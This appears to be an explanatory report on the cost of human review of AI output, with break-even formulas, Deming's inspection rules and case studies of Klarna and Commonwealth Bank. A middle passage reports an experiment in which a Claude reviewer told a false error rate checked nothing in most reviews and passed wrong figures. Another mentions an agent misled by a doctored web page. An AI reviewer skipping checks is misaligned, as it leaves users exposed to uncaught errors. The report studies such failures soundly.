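# What happens to human review of AI when firms find it too expensive

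## Human review of AI systems and what it costs

In human review of an AI system, a person checks the system's output or proposed actions and can change or stop them. Firms use such checks on chatbots that answer customers, software that helps decide insurance claims, automated inspection in factories, and programs that write code. An AI system can produce work much faster than people can read it, so a firm that has people review everything may end up paying for much of the labour it had hoped to save. Whether the firm then drops the check, keeps it in name only, hands it to software, or pays for it depends largely on the price of each review, how many errors the reviewer catches, and who pays when an error gets through.

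### AI agents and the points at which people check them

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. An ordinary chatbot only produces text, but an AI agent can also act, for example by paying a customer's refund instead of just telling her that the firm owes it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, say that an agent receives a goal, breaks it into steps, uses tools such as databases and search engines, and repeats until it has met the goal. The extra steps make an agent's work harder to check, because it can reach a correct answer by a faulty method that may fail on the next case, and a person who sees only the answer won't see the fault.

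The earliest human check is approval before an action. The agent prepares a step, such as a payment, and waits for a person to approve it. In the strict sense, a system has a human in the loop only if it cannot complete the step without that approval, though many writers use the phrase for almost any human involvement. The firm can decide in advance which steps need approval, such as every payment above $500, or let the system request approval as it works. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes combining the two, so that the software coordinating the agents can also request human review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

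In a review of finished work, a person reads a letter, claim decision or piece of code after the system completes it and before it takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, favour having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, since people judge related actions better side by side. They also warn that the output alone does not reveal every error an agent makes along the way, so they want some checking while it runs.

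In sampled review, people check a fraction of the cases, usually after the fact, when a customer may already have acted on a wrong answer. Sampling mainly helps the firm estimate how often the system errs and discover failures that nobody had anticipated. For that reason, Badagi and colleagues recommend drawing the sample from all outputs, including those that score well on automated tests.

Escalation transfers a case from the AI system to a person when a rule or monitor triggers it or the customer requests it. A common rule escalates a case when an automated confidence score falls below a threshold, but a confident wrong answer may not trigger any escalation. The threshold also affects how much the firm spends on human review. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models the cost of a case as a sum in which each escalated decision costs more than an autonomous one. A firm that escalates less pays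 less for people but exposes itself to more of the agent's errors.

### Fallback staff and reviewers

Escalation in customer service is a fallback, though it is easily mistaken for review. A chatbot usually answers first, and an employee takes over when the chatbot fails or the customer insists on a person. The employee solves that customer's problem but does not see what the chatbot told other customers and cannot correct it. Badagi and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe human review in medicine, law and finance as a layer of assurance, "not a fallback for when automation fails".

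Helping the customers a chatbot passes to employees is a different job from checking the conversations it closes alone. Suppose a chatbot takes 10,000 conversations in a week, passes 2,000 to employees and closes the other 8,000. If 2% of the closed conversations contain a wrong answer, 160 customers leave with one. If the firm doubles its staff, the 2,000 customers who need a person wait less, but the same 160 still leave with a wrong answer. To find those errors, somebody has to read conversations the chatbot closed. An existing employee who did this one day a week would give the firm sampled review without hiring anyone.

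Escalation becomes review when the person who receives the case also examines the system's proposed answer and may overturn it. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of whether a firm reviews its AI system's answers. A firm may announce a reversal, meaning that it withdraws some or all of a cut in staff or checks that it had justified by AI, and rehire people who only answer overflow calls. This restores capacity, but it restores review only if those people also examine the system's answers and can overturn them.

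### What a review costs

The most visible cost of human review is wages, which are the time each review takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly pay. Reviews can take a long time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compares AI output with the work of experts. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task, and graders needed 109 minutes to judge a finished attempt, or 27% of that time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, even an AI system that works instantly and never errs can make the whole process at most 3.7 times faster. Lijo estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, makes it between 1.1 and 3.6 times faster, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. A better model raises the low end of that range, but only faster review can raise the 3.7 limit.

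Waiting for review also slows the work. If an agent needs ten minutes for its own part of a task but stops five times for approval and waits twelve minutes each time, the task takes seventy minutes, of which the reviewer may have spent only two or three reading. Grouping the requests shortens the wait, but the agent may have built an hour's work on an early mistake by the time anyone reviews it. The firm can also keep reviewers on duty to answer quickly, but then it pays them even when there are no requests.

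Reviewers' attention is more limited than their working time. The person who approves an agent's steps has to keep its plan, earlier actions and choice of tools in mind, and most requests turn out to be fine. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan. In the extreme case, known as rubber-stamping, reviewers approve requests without examining them, and the firm still pays their wages. Reviewers also tend to miss errors they rarely see. Breaks, rotation between tasks and errors planted to test the reviewer can help, but they all take paid time.

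When firms budget for human review, the cost they most easily omit is that of keeping reviewers skilled. A reviewer has to know the work well enough to see that a fluent answer is wrong, and people who no longer do the work lose that ability. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly perform the underlying task without AI, and that firms retrain them. Those hours produce no reviews, so a firm that divides its wage bill by the number of cases checked will see them as waste.

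### The break-even rule

A firm that considers only its own money can set these costs against the losses that review prevents. Let *p* be the probability that a case contains an error, *L* the loss that the error causes if nobody catches it, and *s* the share of that loss that the firm bears. Without review, the firm expects to lose *p·L·s* on each case. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* the full cost of one review. With review, the firm pays *c* and still expects to lose *p·(1 − d)·L·s* through the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper course when

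*c + p·(1 − d)·L·s < p·L·s*

and subtracting the right-hand side's uncaught part from both sides leaves

*p·d·L·s > c*.

Review saves a firm money when it costs less than the expected loss to the firm that it prevents. The figures below use made-up inputs to illustrate this. The review costs assume three minutes at $30 an hour for the chat reply, fifteen minutes at $100 an hour for the claim, and half an hour at $120 an hour for the code.

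| Illustration | *p* | *d* | *L* | *s* | Loss prevented for the firm | Review cost *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 2% | 70% | $40 | 1 | $0.56 | $1.50 |
| Claim denial, insurer bears all of the loss | 10% | 80% | $2,000 | 1 | $160 | $25 |
| Claim denial, insurer bears 1% | 10% | 80% | $2,000 | 0.01 | $1.60 | $25 |
| Code change | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | 1 | $500 | $60 |

On these numbers, the firm should not read each chat reply before it goes out. But this conclusion depends heavily on the $40 figure. If a wrong reply cost the firm more than about $107, because some customers leave for good, review would be worth the expense. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) objects to all such formulas on the grounds that the cost of letting a defect through is mostly damage to reputation, for which nobody has a reliable figure.

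Reviewing a claim denial costs $25 and prevents $160 of loss on average, so it saves the insurer money if the insurer bears the whole loss. With the same reviewer accuracy and error rate, an insurer that bears only 1% of the loss saves just $1.60 by spending that $25. Without review, policyholders would bear the other $158.40. Review saves this insurer money only if it bears more than about 16% of the loss. Complaints, lawsuits and fines can raise that share, and it stays low when patients do not appeal. The rule therefore predicts what a cost-minimising firm will do, which may be far from what is best for everyone affected.

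Reviewing the code change saves more than it costs if the reviewer catches more than 6% of the errors. The $100,000 figure is doubtful, though, because it has to be an average over all errors, and most mistakes in code cost little. If the average were $5,000, the same review would cost $60 and prevent $25 of loss.

The simple rule leaves out the cost of correcting a caught error. The firm saves only the difference between the loss and that cost. The rule also leaves out the cases reviewers stop that were fine. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a fuller version for payment fraud, with terms for the fraud that human reviewers would also have missed and the legitimate payments that the software blocks.

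*READY or Not* (2026) tests whether combinations of an agent and a human fallback path can meet a set reliability target, and its results depend heavily on the detection rate assumed for human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that had to go to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent. Both rates were assumptions, and firms that promise human review seldom publish a measured one.

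Detection also depends on how long the reviewer looks. In Lijo's model, a mistake in a draft takes five minutes to find on average, so a reviewer who looks for five minutes finds it 63% of the time, and one who looks for ten minutes finds it 86% of the time. If an uncaught mistake wastes ten hours and a caught one wastes ten minutes, checking saves time overall once the error rate exceeds about 0.85%. For a system that errs in 10% of drafts, the best check lasts about twelve minutes and leaves mistakes in 0.85% of drafts. Halving the system's error rate leaves that 0.85% unchanged, because the best check becomes shorter. The exact match depends on the assumed search curve, but the result still gives a reason to doubt that a more accurate AI system will by itself make the final product more accurate.

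### Inspecting everything or nothing

Long before AI, factories had to decide which suppliers and parts to check. The usual reference is *Out of the Crisis* (1986), by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, cited here in its Spanish edition, *Fuera de crisis*. The break-even rule compares *k₁*, the cost of inspecting one part, with *k₂*, the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. When the fraction of bad parts is known and stable, the cheapest policy is to inspect no parts if that fraction is below *k₁/k₂* and every part if it is above. The rule assumes that the inspector is perfect and that the firm bears the whole loss.

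It may seem odd that checking a tenth or a half is never cheapest. Suppose that the firm reviews a randomly chosen fraction *r* of its cases. Its expected cost per case is

*p·L·s + r·(c − p·d·L·s)*.

The bracket has the same value for every case, so the firm should review every case if the value is negative, because each review saves money, and none if it is positive, because each review loses money. At exactly zero, the choice makes no difference. An imperfect inspector changes the bracket's value, but the argument still holds as long as the detection rate doesn't depend on how many cases the inspector sees. Human inspectors may not meet that condition because of approval fatigue.

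*Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a quality-control newsletter from SPC for Excel, retells one of the book's examples in English. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than one circuit in a hundred was bad. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000. Testing therefore lost the firm almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with sixty of them.

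Another of Deming's examples, from a bank, looks more like checking AI output. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting a mistake discovered later cost $500, and at least one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake. The break-even rate is one in two thousand, so under Deming's rule the bank should check every transaction. But he adds that a checker in such work finds perhaps half of the mistakes, at best two in three. If checkers find half, and one transaction in a thousand contains a mistake, each check prevents an average loss of 25 cents, the same as its cost. For critical work, Deming recommended having two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results.

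Deming's set-up also assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves and that a bad part always makes that test fail. A manager who stops inspecting parts therefore still finds out about the bad ones, and pays for them. AI systems often don't meet this condition. For example, a wrong chatbot answer may not go through any later test.

### When the error rate is unknown or drifts

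Before adopting Deming's policy of inspecting nothing, a firm needs past records that show which side of the break-even point the supplier's parts fall on, and it should keep inspecting some of them afterwards. SPC for Excel likewise explains that "no inspection" means enough inspection to know that the process remains stable. Close to the break-even point, where inspecting everything and inspecting nothing cost about the same, Deming would inspect everything to gather information faster.

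When quality swings unpredictably from one side to the other, he calls it a state of chaos and gives rules for it from Joyce Orsini's 1982 dissertation. Under these rules, a firm inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the firm tests 200 items from each lot and screens the rest of the lot if even one is bad. Sampling makes sense here because a sample from an unstable process gives information about the rest of the lot, which a sample from a stable process does not.

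An AI system's performance can change without any action by the firm that uses it. Providers of hosted models update them, sometimes without notice. Badagi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a travel assistant that reliably lists non-stop flights first until a silent update, after which it occasionally ignores the instruction. No error message appears, and the problem is discovered only weeks later, when customer satisfaction falls. The mix of cases the system handles can also change. A firm that stopped all review when the error rate was low would have no measurement showing that the rate had risen. Baudin considers detecting such changes a proper purpose of inspection in its own right. If a supplier's record is three bad parts in a million, he would treat a single bad part in today's delivery as evidence that something has changed, and inspect every incoming part until he is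 confident that the supplier's performance has recovered.

A mistaken belief about the error rate can cause large losses, as Lijo showed with an automated reviewer, an AI system that checks another AI system's work. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked financial briefs against company filings, and its instructions stated how much time each lookup took and how much each missed error would lose. When given the true error rate, it nearly followed the inspection rule. It looked up either nothing or all nine items in 96% of reviews, and it switched between the two near the break-even rate. Then Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the figure was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in most reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the stated times, it saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later loss.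 The experiment tested one model that was told these times explicitly, so it doesn't measure how people behave. It does isolate the danger in the rule, because the reviewer's only disadvantage was a wrong value of *p*, the error rate.

Deming remarks that the problem would vanish if each lot came with a label stating its defect rate, because the firm could then apply the all-or-nothing rule to each lot, inspecting every item or none. Firms that escalate cases by confidence score are trying to use the score as such a label. They can review all of the doubtful cases and none of the routine ones, but this works only as well as the score separates the two. A firm can test the separation by reviewing a sample of the unescalated cases, although confirming a very low error rate takes hundreds of checks that find no errors.

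The all-or-nothing result also fails when errors multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a doctored web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one. In the book's formula, the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed, so partial review can be cheapest. With one setting for how fast errors spread, the formula leaves about 78% of actions unreviewed when the basic harm per action is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80%. Once the basic harm exceeds the review cost, the formula has a person check every action. The book presents the formula as a conceptual model whose parameters "are not estimated anywhere".

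## Klarna's customer-service chatbot and the return of human agents

Klarna is a Swedish payments company and bank, best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later. Early in 2024 it launched a chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, that soon handled most of its customer-service chats. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again. The evidence suggests that Klarna bought less work from outside firms and stopped replacing employees who left, and later changed how it recruits human agents. The chatbot kept answering customers throughout. In a common but less well supported version of the story, Klarna fired 700 people and then had to hire them back. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), still told it roughly this way in August 2026.

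### The launch and the change of course

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna, which had begun 2023 with steep losses, expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million.

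Siemiatkowski changed his tone in an interview with Bloomberg in May 2025. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He immediately added that Klarna should invest in the quality of its human support, so he may have been criticising cheap outsourced agents as much as software, though many readers took his remarks as a verdict on the chatbot.

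The recruitment drive began with two freelance agents. Siemiatkowski described an "Uber type of setup" in which people choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that he hoped these freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Klarna therefore still had thousands of people answering customers when it announced it was bringing humans back. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from the freelancers, the company would still not replace employees who left, and that it remained "very much still AI-first".

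By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). The following February, he described the next stage of Klarna's recruitment of human agents, in which the company asks its "most passionate" customers whether they want to work part-time in customer service from home (Charlie Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*).

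### The chatbot's share of enquiries

None of the published figures shows work moving back from the chatbot to people. In May 2025, the month of the interview, a Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the assistant handled two-thirds of all enquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. These look like the launch figures. The drop from eleven minutes to two reported then is 82%, and the other two numbers are identical. Klarna may have been repeating its first month's results, in which case the assistant's share of enquiries could have risen or fallen since without anyone outside the company knowing.

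The November figure is better evidence that the chatbot's workload grew, since the work of 853 agents is 22% more than that of 700. But Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to that autumn, so the chatbot could have done more work while handling a smaller share of enquiries. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) gives about 1.3 million enquiries a month, far below the 2.3 million conversations of the first month, but it is a brief secondary account and may count enquiries differently from how Klarna counted conversations. Even a real drop in volume need not mean a smaller share, because human agents may also have received fewer enquiries.

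### Who lost work

Most of the people who answered Klarna's customers worked for other companies. Klarna's *Annual report* for 2025 says it has "strategically chosen to outsource its customer service operations". This allowed Siemiatkowski to say in 2026 that no one at Klarna had lost their job, because the company had cut back its outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. People at the outsourcing firms may well have lost theirs, but Klarna's headcount figures do not include them.

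According to Banking Dive, Klarna itself had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, a fall of 21% each year. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Klarna attributed the reduction to a strategic decision to cut headcount and use AI. Parameter puts natural attrition at up to 20% of employees a year, so a company that hired nobody could shrink almost as fast as Klarna did without dismissing anyone. Siemiatkowski's claim is therefore plausible, though the figures don't establish why each person left.

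Customer Experience Dive nevertheless says Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the assistant. It quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying the company lost customer-service representatives with institutional knowledge. The article does not say how many workers were laid off or who employed them. If they worked for the outsourcing firms, her account and Siemiatkowski's can both be true.

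The number 700 came from an estimate of workload. It implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month. Handling those one at a time, at eleven minutes each, would take an agent 600 hours, so the estimate makes sense only if agents handle several chats at once or if much of the eleven minutes is waiting. Klarna had also laid off about 700 employees in 2022, before the chatbot existed, which probably added to the confusion. According to the headline of an article reposted on mediumis.pages.dev, the two events were unconnected.

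There is also no sign that the people who lost work came back. Klarna recruited freelancers and, later, customers. It therefore reversed course at most partially, lifting a hiring pause of more than a year for one kind of worker while the rest of the company continued to shrink. Klarna (2026) reported in February that headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company will not replace people who leave.

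### What Klarna spent on service

Klarna's accounts offer a partial check on the savings. They report one line for customer service and operations together.

| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 (chatbot launched in February) | $203 million | −15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | +19% |
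| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | +14% |

The newsletter Fintech Takes went through the listing documents and pointed out that costs fell by $47 million in the year before the chatbot's launch and by $37 million in the year after. Something other than the chatbot must have caused the first reduction, and it may have contributed to the second.

Service and operations costs have since risen, but the business has also grown. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported 27% more revenue than a year earlier, 18% more payment volume and 8% more active consumers. Service and operations therefore cost less per dollar of revenue than a year earlier, but about 5% more per active consumer.

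Klarna could still have saved the $60 million it claimed even though its customer-service costs rose, because the saving is measured against what it would otherwise have spent on people. Outsiders can't check that comparison or tell how much of the increase came from hiring people, since the accounts don't separate the costs of the chatbot, the outsourced agents and the new freelancers. Leggett wondered how far Klarna had managed the appearance of its savings for its September 2025 listing.

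### What the satisfaction figures can show

Klarna has reported similar customer satisfaction results at least three times. It said in its launch announcement that the chatbot was on par with human agents, reported "no drop in consumer satisfaction" for the first quarter of 2025, and repeated in its third-quarter presentation that the two were on par. If Siemiatkowski's "lower quality" referred to the chatbot, these measurements did not show it.

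Klarna could easily have missed a decline in service quality. It surveys customers after they contact first-line support by phone or chat, and asks whether they were satisfied and whether the contact resolved their problem. But the chatbot and the human agents handle different problems. Leggett notes that simple, repetitive questions suit automation and that complicated ones go to people. Suppose human agents used to satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If a chatbot takes over the simple questions and satisfies 70% of those customers, its score will match that of the agents who still handle the hard ones, even though it is 20 percentage points below what the agents used to score on simple questions.

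A satisfaction survey also records how the customer felt at the end of the chat, when a confident wrong answer can seem like a good one. The 25% drop in repeat enquiries is stronger evidence of accuracy, since customers who get a useless answer tend to come back. But that measure misses customers who give up or never learn that the answer was wrong. Siemiatkowski has also cited a net promoter score of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would readily recommend the company minus the percentage who would not. That score covers Klarna as a whole, so customers who like the app and have never needed support can raise it.

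Leggett says customers complained of generic answers and that the chatbot could not handle nuanced questions, but she gives no count. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found it "underwhelming". It recited the documentation and soon passed him to a person, though he praised it for not making things up. He thought it worked mainly as a filter in front of customer support. One person's test can't establish how the chatbot usually behaves, but it suggests that the complaints and the survey results could both be accurate if most customers ask something simple and leave content, while a minority have to get past the chatbot to reach someone who can solve their problem. An average over all chats would hide that minority, so simple and complicated questions would need separate scores.

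### Basic service by AI, premium service by people

Siemiatkowski now describes a service with two tiers, in which AI handles basic questions and people provide what he calls VIP service. When he presented the plan on a podcast, the host, Harry Stebbings, objected that human agents are often unprepared for work at that level and need a lot of training. Siemiatkowski replied that this was why Klarna was recruiting customers, who already know the product and can sympathise with other users. He said that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". Charlie Mitchell's report of the interview contains no figures for satisfaction. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a small programme may also do better than the thousands of agents Klarna would need to replace its outsourcing.

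It's also unclear who counts as a VIP. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said that everyone who wants a human connection should get one, which would open the premium tier to anybody who asks. This is consistent with his 2025 promise that there would always be a human for customers who wanted one. It also matches current practice as described in the annual report, which is that customers whose problem the assistant cannot resolve can ask it for a human agent or request a callback through the website. The promise would become much narrower if Klarna reserved human agents for its most valuable customers, such as the 2 million who pay for a membership, but the plan as reported includes no such restriction.

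The company still has reasons to keep the number of human agents low. For the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers, revenue of $1,009 million and a net loss of $65 million, which was $30 million smaller than a year earlier. On the day it published those results, it opened a waiting list for a personal shopping assistant that finds and buys products. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) calls the assistant the "Klarna AI-assistant", but it is separate from the customer-service chatbot.

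### Who checks the chatbot's answers

All of these changes concern fallback staff, so they don't show whether anyone reads the conversations that the chatbot closes by itself. According to its annual report, Klarna looks for problems in its service by surveying customers, recording every complaint and classifying its cause, and reviewing its outsourcing firms' performance figures every week. In 2025 it also launched an AI version of Siemiatkowski that collects customers' suggestions, which language models then summarise.

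In the report's account of customer support, the check closest to sampled review is done by "vendor quality assurance teams", who evaluate cases to make sure that vulnerable customers are treated fairly. The report does not specify whether those cases include chats without a human agent. Klarna may well have people who read such chats, but there is no public evidence that it cut this kind of review in 2024 or restored it in 2025.

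A rough calculation shows why a company in Klarna's position would not review every conversation. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, about as long as the customer spent, and earns the freelancers' starting rate of $41, assuming that rate is hourly. Reading all 2.3 million conversations in a month would take about 77,000 hours and cost $3.2 million. That is $38 million a year, nearly all of the $40 million that Klarna expected the chatbot to add to its profit. Reading a random 1% would cost about $380,000 a year and cover 23,000 conversations a month, enough to estimate the error rate closely and notice if it rose. Outsourced reviewers would probably cost less, but difficult cases would take longer than two minutes.

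Whether Klarna gains from finding those errors depends on who pays for them. If the chatbot gave a customer the wrong due date and she paid late, she could owe Klarna a reminder fee. According to Fintech Takes, consumer fees, mostly reminder fees, made up 16% of Klarna's transaction and service revenue in 2024. In its complaints procedure, Klarna promises to put customers back in the position they were in before an error by the company, with a refund if necessary. The customer would therefore bear the loss unless she realised that the chatbot had misled her and complained, in which case Klarna would bear it.

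Lost trust could shift more of the loss from wrong answers to Klarna. In *Q3 2025 Klarna Group PLC Earnings Call* (2025), AllMind AI's transcript of the November 2025 call, Siemiatkowski predicted that AI agents would soon move people's data and preferences between financial companies, and that customers would then stay with a company because they trust it. If he is right, wrong answers will cost Klarna more, but only when customers discover them.

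## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: 45 job cuts withdrawn

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer its phones. About three weeks later it apologised and withdrew the cuts. It let the affected employees stay in their jobs, whereas Klarna recruited freelancers and later its own customers to answer enquiries. But in 2026 Commonwealth Bank moved its calls and messages onto a new AI platform and cut hundreds of other jobs, mostly in technology.

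### From the voice bot to the apology

The system was a voice bot, software that talks with callers, that went live on the bank's enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where appropriate. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, citing the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bot handled identity checks and balance enquiries.

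In late July the bank told the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, that it no longer needed 45 roles in direct banking. The union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* puts the total at 90 job cuts. The others included jobs answering customers' chat messages, work the bank also does in India. Lahiri reported for Reuters that the bank denied moving the jobs overseas.

The bank justified the 45 cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Employees told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union asked for proof. According to its article *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the bank gave no evidence for the reduction, withheld its health and safety risk assessment and would not explain how it had chosen the roles. The union then took the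 dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal.

The bank withdrew the job cuts on 21 August, after a three-week review, according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. In a statement to Information Age, it admitted that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. The 45 employees could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. The bank did not name the missing considerations in its statement, but the Finance Sector Union wrote in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that management had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

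### Calls handled and work saved

The bank and its employees may both have been right about the calls. If a bot removes 2,000 calls a week while other causes add 5,000, employees still answer 3,000 more than before. Lee reports in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, also citing the Financial Review, that the bank stood by its figure of 2,000 while conceding that calls had risen. The number of people a call centre needs depends on all the work that reaches them.

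A count of calls is also a poor measure of the work a bot saves. Suppose a call centre receives 4,000 simple calls a week, which take an employee two minutes each, and 6,000 complicated ones, which take eight. Employees spend 56,000 minutes a week on the phone. If a bot takes over every simple call, they answer 40% fewer calls but spend only 8,000 fewer minutes on the phone, a reduction of 14%.

Some of the bot's calls will also fail. Say that a quarter of the simple callers don't get what they need and ring back, and that an employee spends four minutes on each of them, partly on hearing what went wrong. Say also that the bot sends one complicated call in ten to the wrong department, where somebody spends five minutes on it before transferring it. The saving in minutes is then

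*4,000 × 2 − 1,000 × 4 − 600 × 5 = 1,000*,

which is less than 2% of the original work. If the bot misdirected 15% of the complicated calls instead of 10%, employees would have more work than before it arrived. The bank could accurately report in every one of these cases that the bot had taken 4,000 calls. And if an older automated menu already dealt with some of the balance enquiries, the bot would save no employee time on those at all.

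In *An industry at risk*, McPherson, the union's assistant national secretary, says calls spiked because the bot could not direct them effectively and frustrated customers rang back repeatedly. She gives no count of repeat calls, and she speaks for one side of the dispute. The admission that the union attributes to management concerns only how long the increase in calls would last, so it does not establish whether the bot caused the increase.

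A fairly simple trial could have distinguished a faulty bot from a busy season. The bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to an employee, then compared how much employee time each group used per caller over the following week, including repeat calls. A busy season would raise the figure for both groups, whereas a bot that misdirected customers or made them call again would raise it only for those who had spoken to the bot. If the bank ran such a trial, it has not published the result.

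### The call figures the bank published

During the dispute, the public learned little about call volumes beyond the reported reduction of 2,000 calls a week. The bank did not publish its total calls before and after the launch, the share of customers who rang back, the share the bot misdirected, or the time employees spent on each call. It is unclear whether anyone had measured the reduction, because most reports say it had already happened, while The Market Online says the bank expected it.

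The bank credited its AI-powered messaging with cutting call-centre waiting times by 40%, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. But waiting times depend on staffing as well as the number of calls, and a bank can shorten them by paying overtime.

*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) later reported that the contact centre fielded about 50,000 phone calls a day. That is 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on whether the figure holds at weekends. The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was therefore between 0.6% and 0.8% of the total, and a 1% rise in demand would more than cancel it.

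A reduction of 2,000 calls a week also looks small for 45 jobs. Information Age puts the contact-centre staff at 2,400 and MPA at about 3,000. Dividing the calls among them gives each person 83 to 146 a week. At that rate, 2,000 calls would occupy 14 to 24 people. This is a rough estimate from figures of different dates, and it would rise to 45 if employees answered only a third to a half of the 50,000 calls and automated menus handled the rest. The bank may also have had reasons other than phone calls, since at least one of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had been working on its messaging system.

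### Why the bank reversed so quickly

The staff who answered the bank's phones were best placed to test its claim. They could see on their own shifts that managers were offering overtime, and their union could gather their reports and make them public. Customers and journalists couldn't observe the workload as directly.

The tribunal made it harder for the bank to ignore these accounts. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, and the bank would have had trouble showing that if its team leaders were covering the phones. It conceded days before a hearing due on 25 August, apparently without the tribunal ruling on the call figures.

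A parallel dispute over 283 technology jobs suggests what the bank might have had to disclose about the 45. In that dispute, the Commission ordered the bank to answer the union's questions. The Finance Sector Union says the bank also had to explain how the jobs it was cutting differed from those it was advertising in India, that the bank's own review found two roles being replaced by jobs there, and that it withdrew 30 of the Indian advertisements. The union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* reports that the bank had kept 11 more roles in other departments, but that the union was still fighting the technology case in September. That case was slower to resolve than the one over the 45 jobs, and it is harder to establish whether jobs in two countries are the same than whether call volumes have risen.

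The reversal was also cheap. Because the 45 employees had not yet left, the bank could cancel the cuts without recruiting or training anyone. Assuming each employee cost A$100,000 a year, the total would be A$4.5 million a year, for a bank that had made about A$10 billion the previous year. iTnews reported in July that the retail bank had about 220 frontline vacancies. Reversing a much larger cut a year after people had left would have been far more expensive.

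### Checking the bot's answers

Withdrawing the cuts preserved the bank's capacity to answer calls. Neither the bank nor the union said publicly whether anyone listened to the calls the bot completed alone, so there is no evidence that the bank cut or restored human review of them.

Sullivan's work came closest to human review of AI. She had been at the bank for 25 years and, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, had spent the last few in a team that wrote scripts and procedures for the messaging system. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* says that she helped test the chatbot's responses and chose not to return after the reversal. The bank lost an experienced employee who had checked the chatbot's output, even though it had offered to keep her job.

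Employees who take repeat calls find out about some of a bot's failures. Handling those calls took overtime and team leaders' time, so in terms of the break-even rule, the bank bore much of the loss from them. Customers bore the rest in the time they spent calling again. The bank's share of the loss helps explain why the problem came to light within weeks, whereas wrong answers that callers believed would not have added to the overtime bill.

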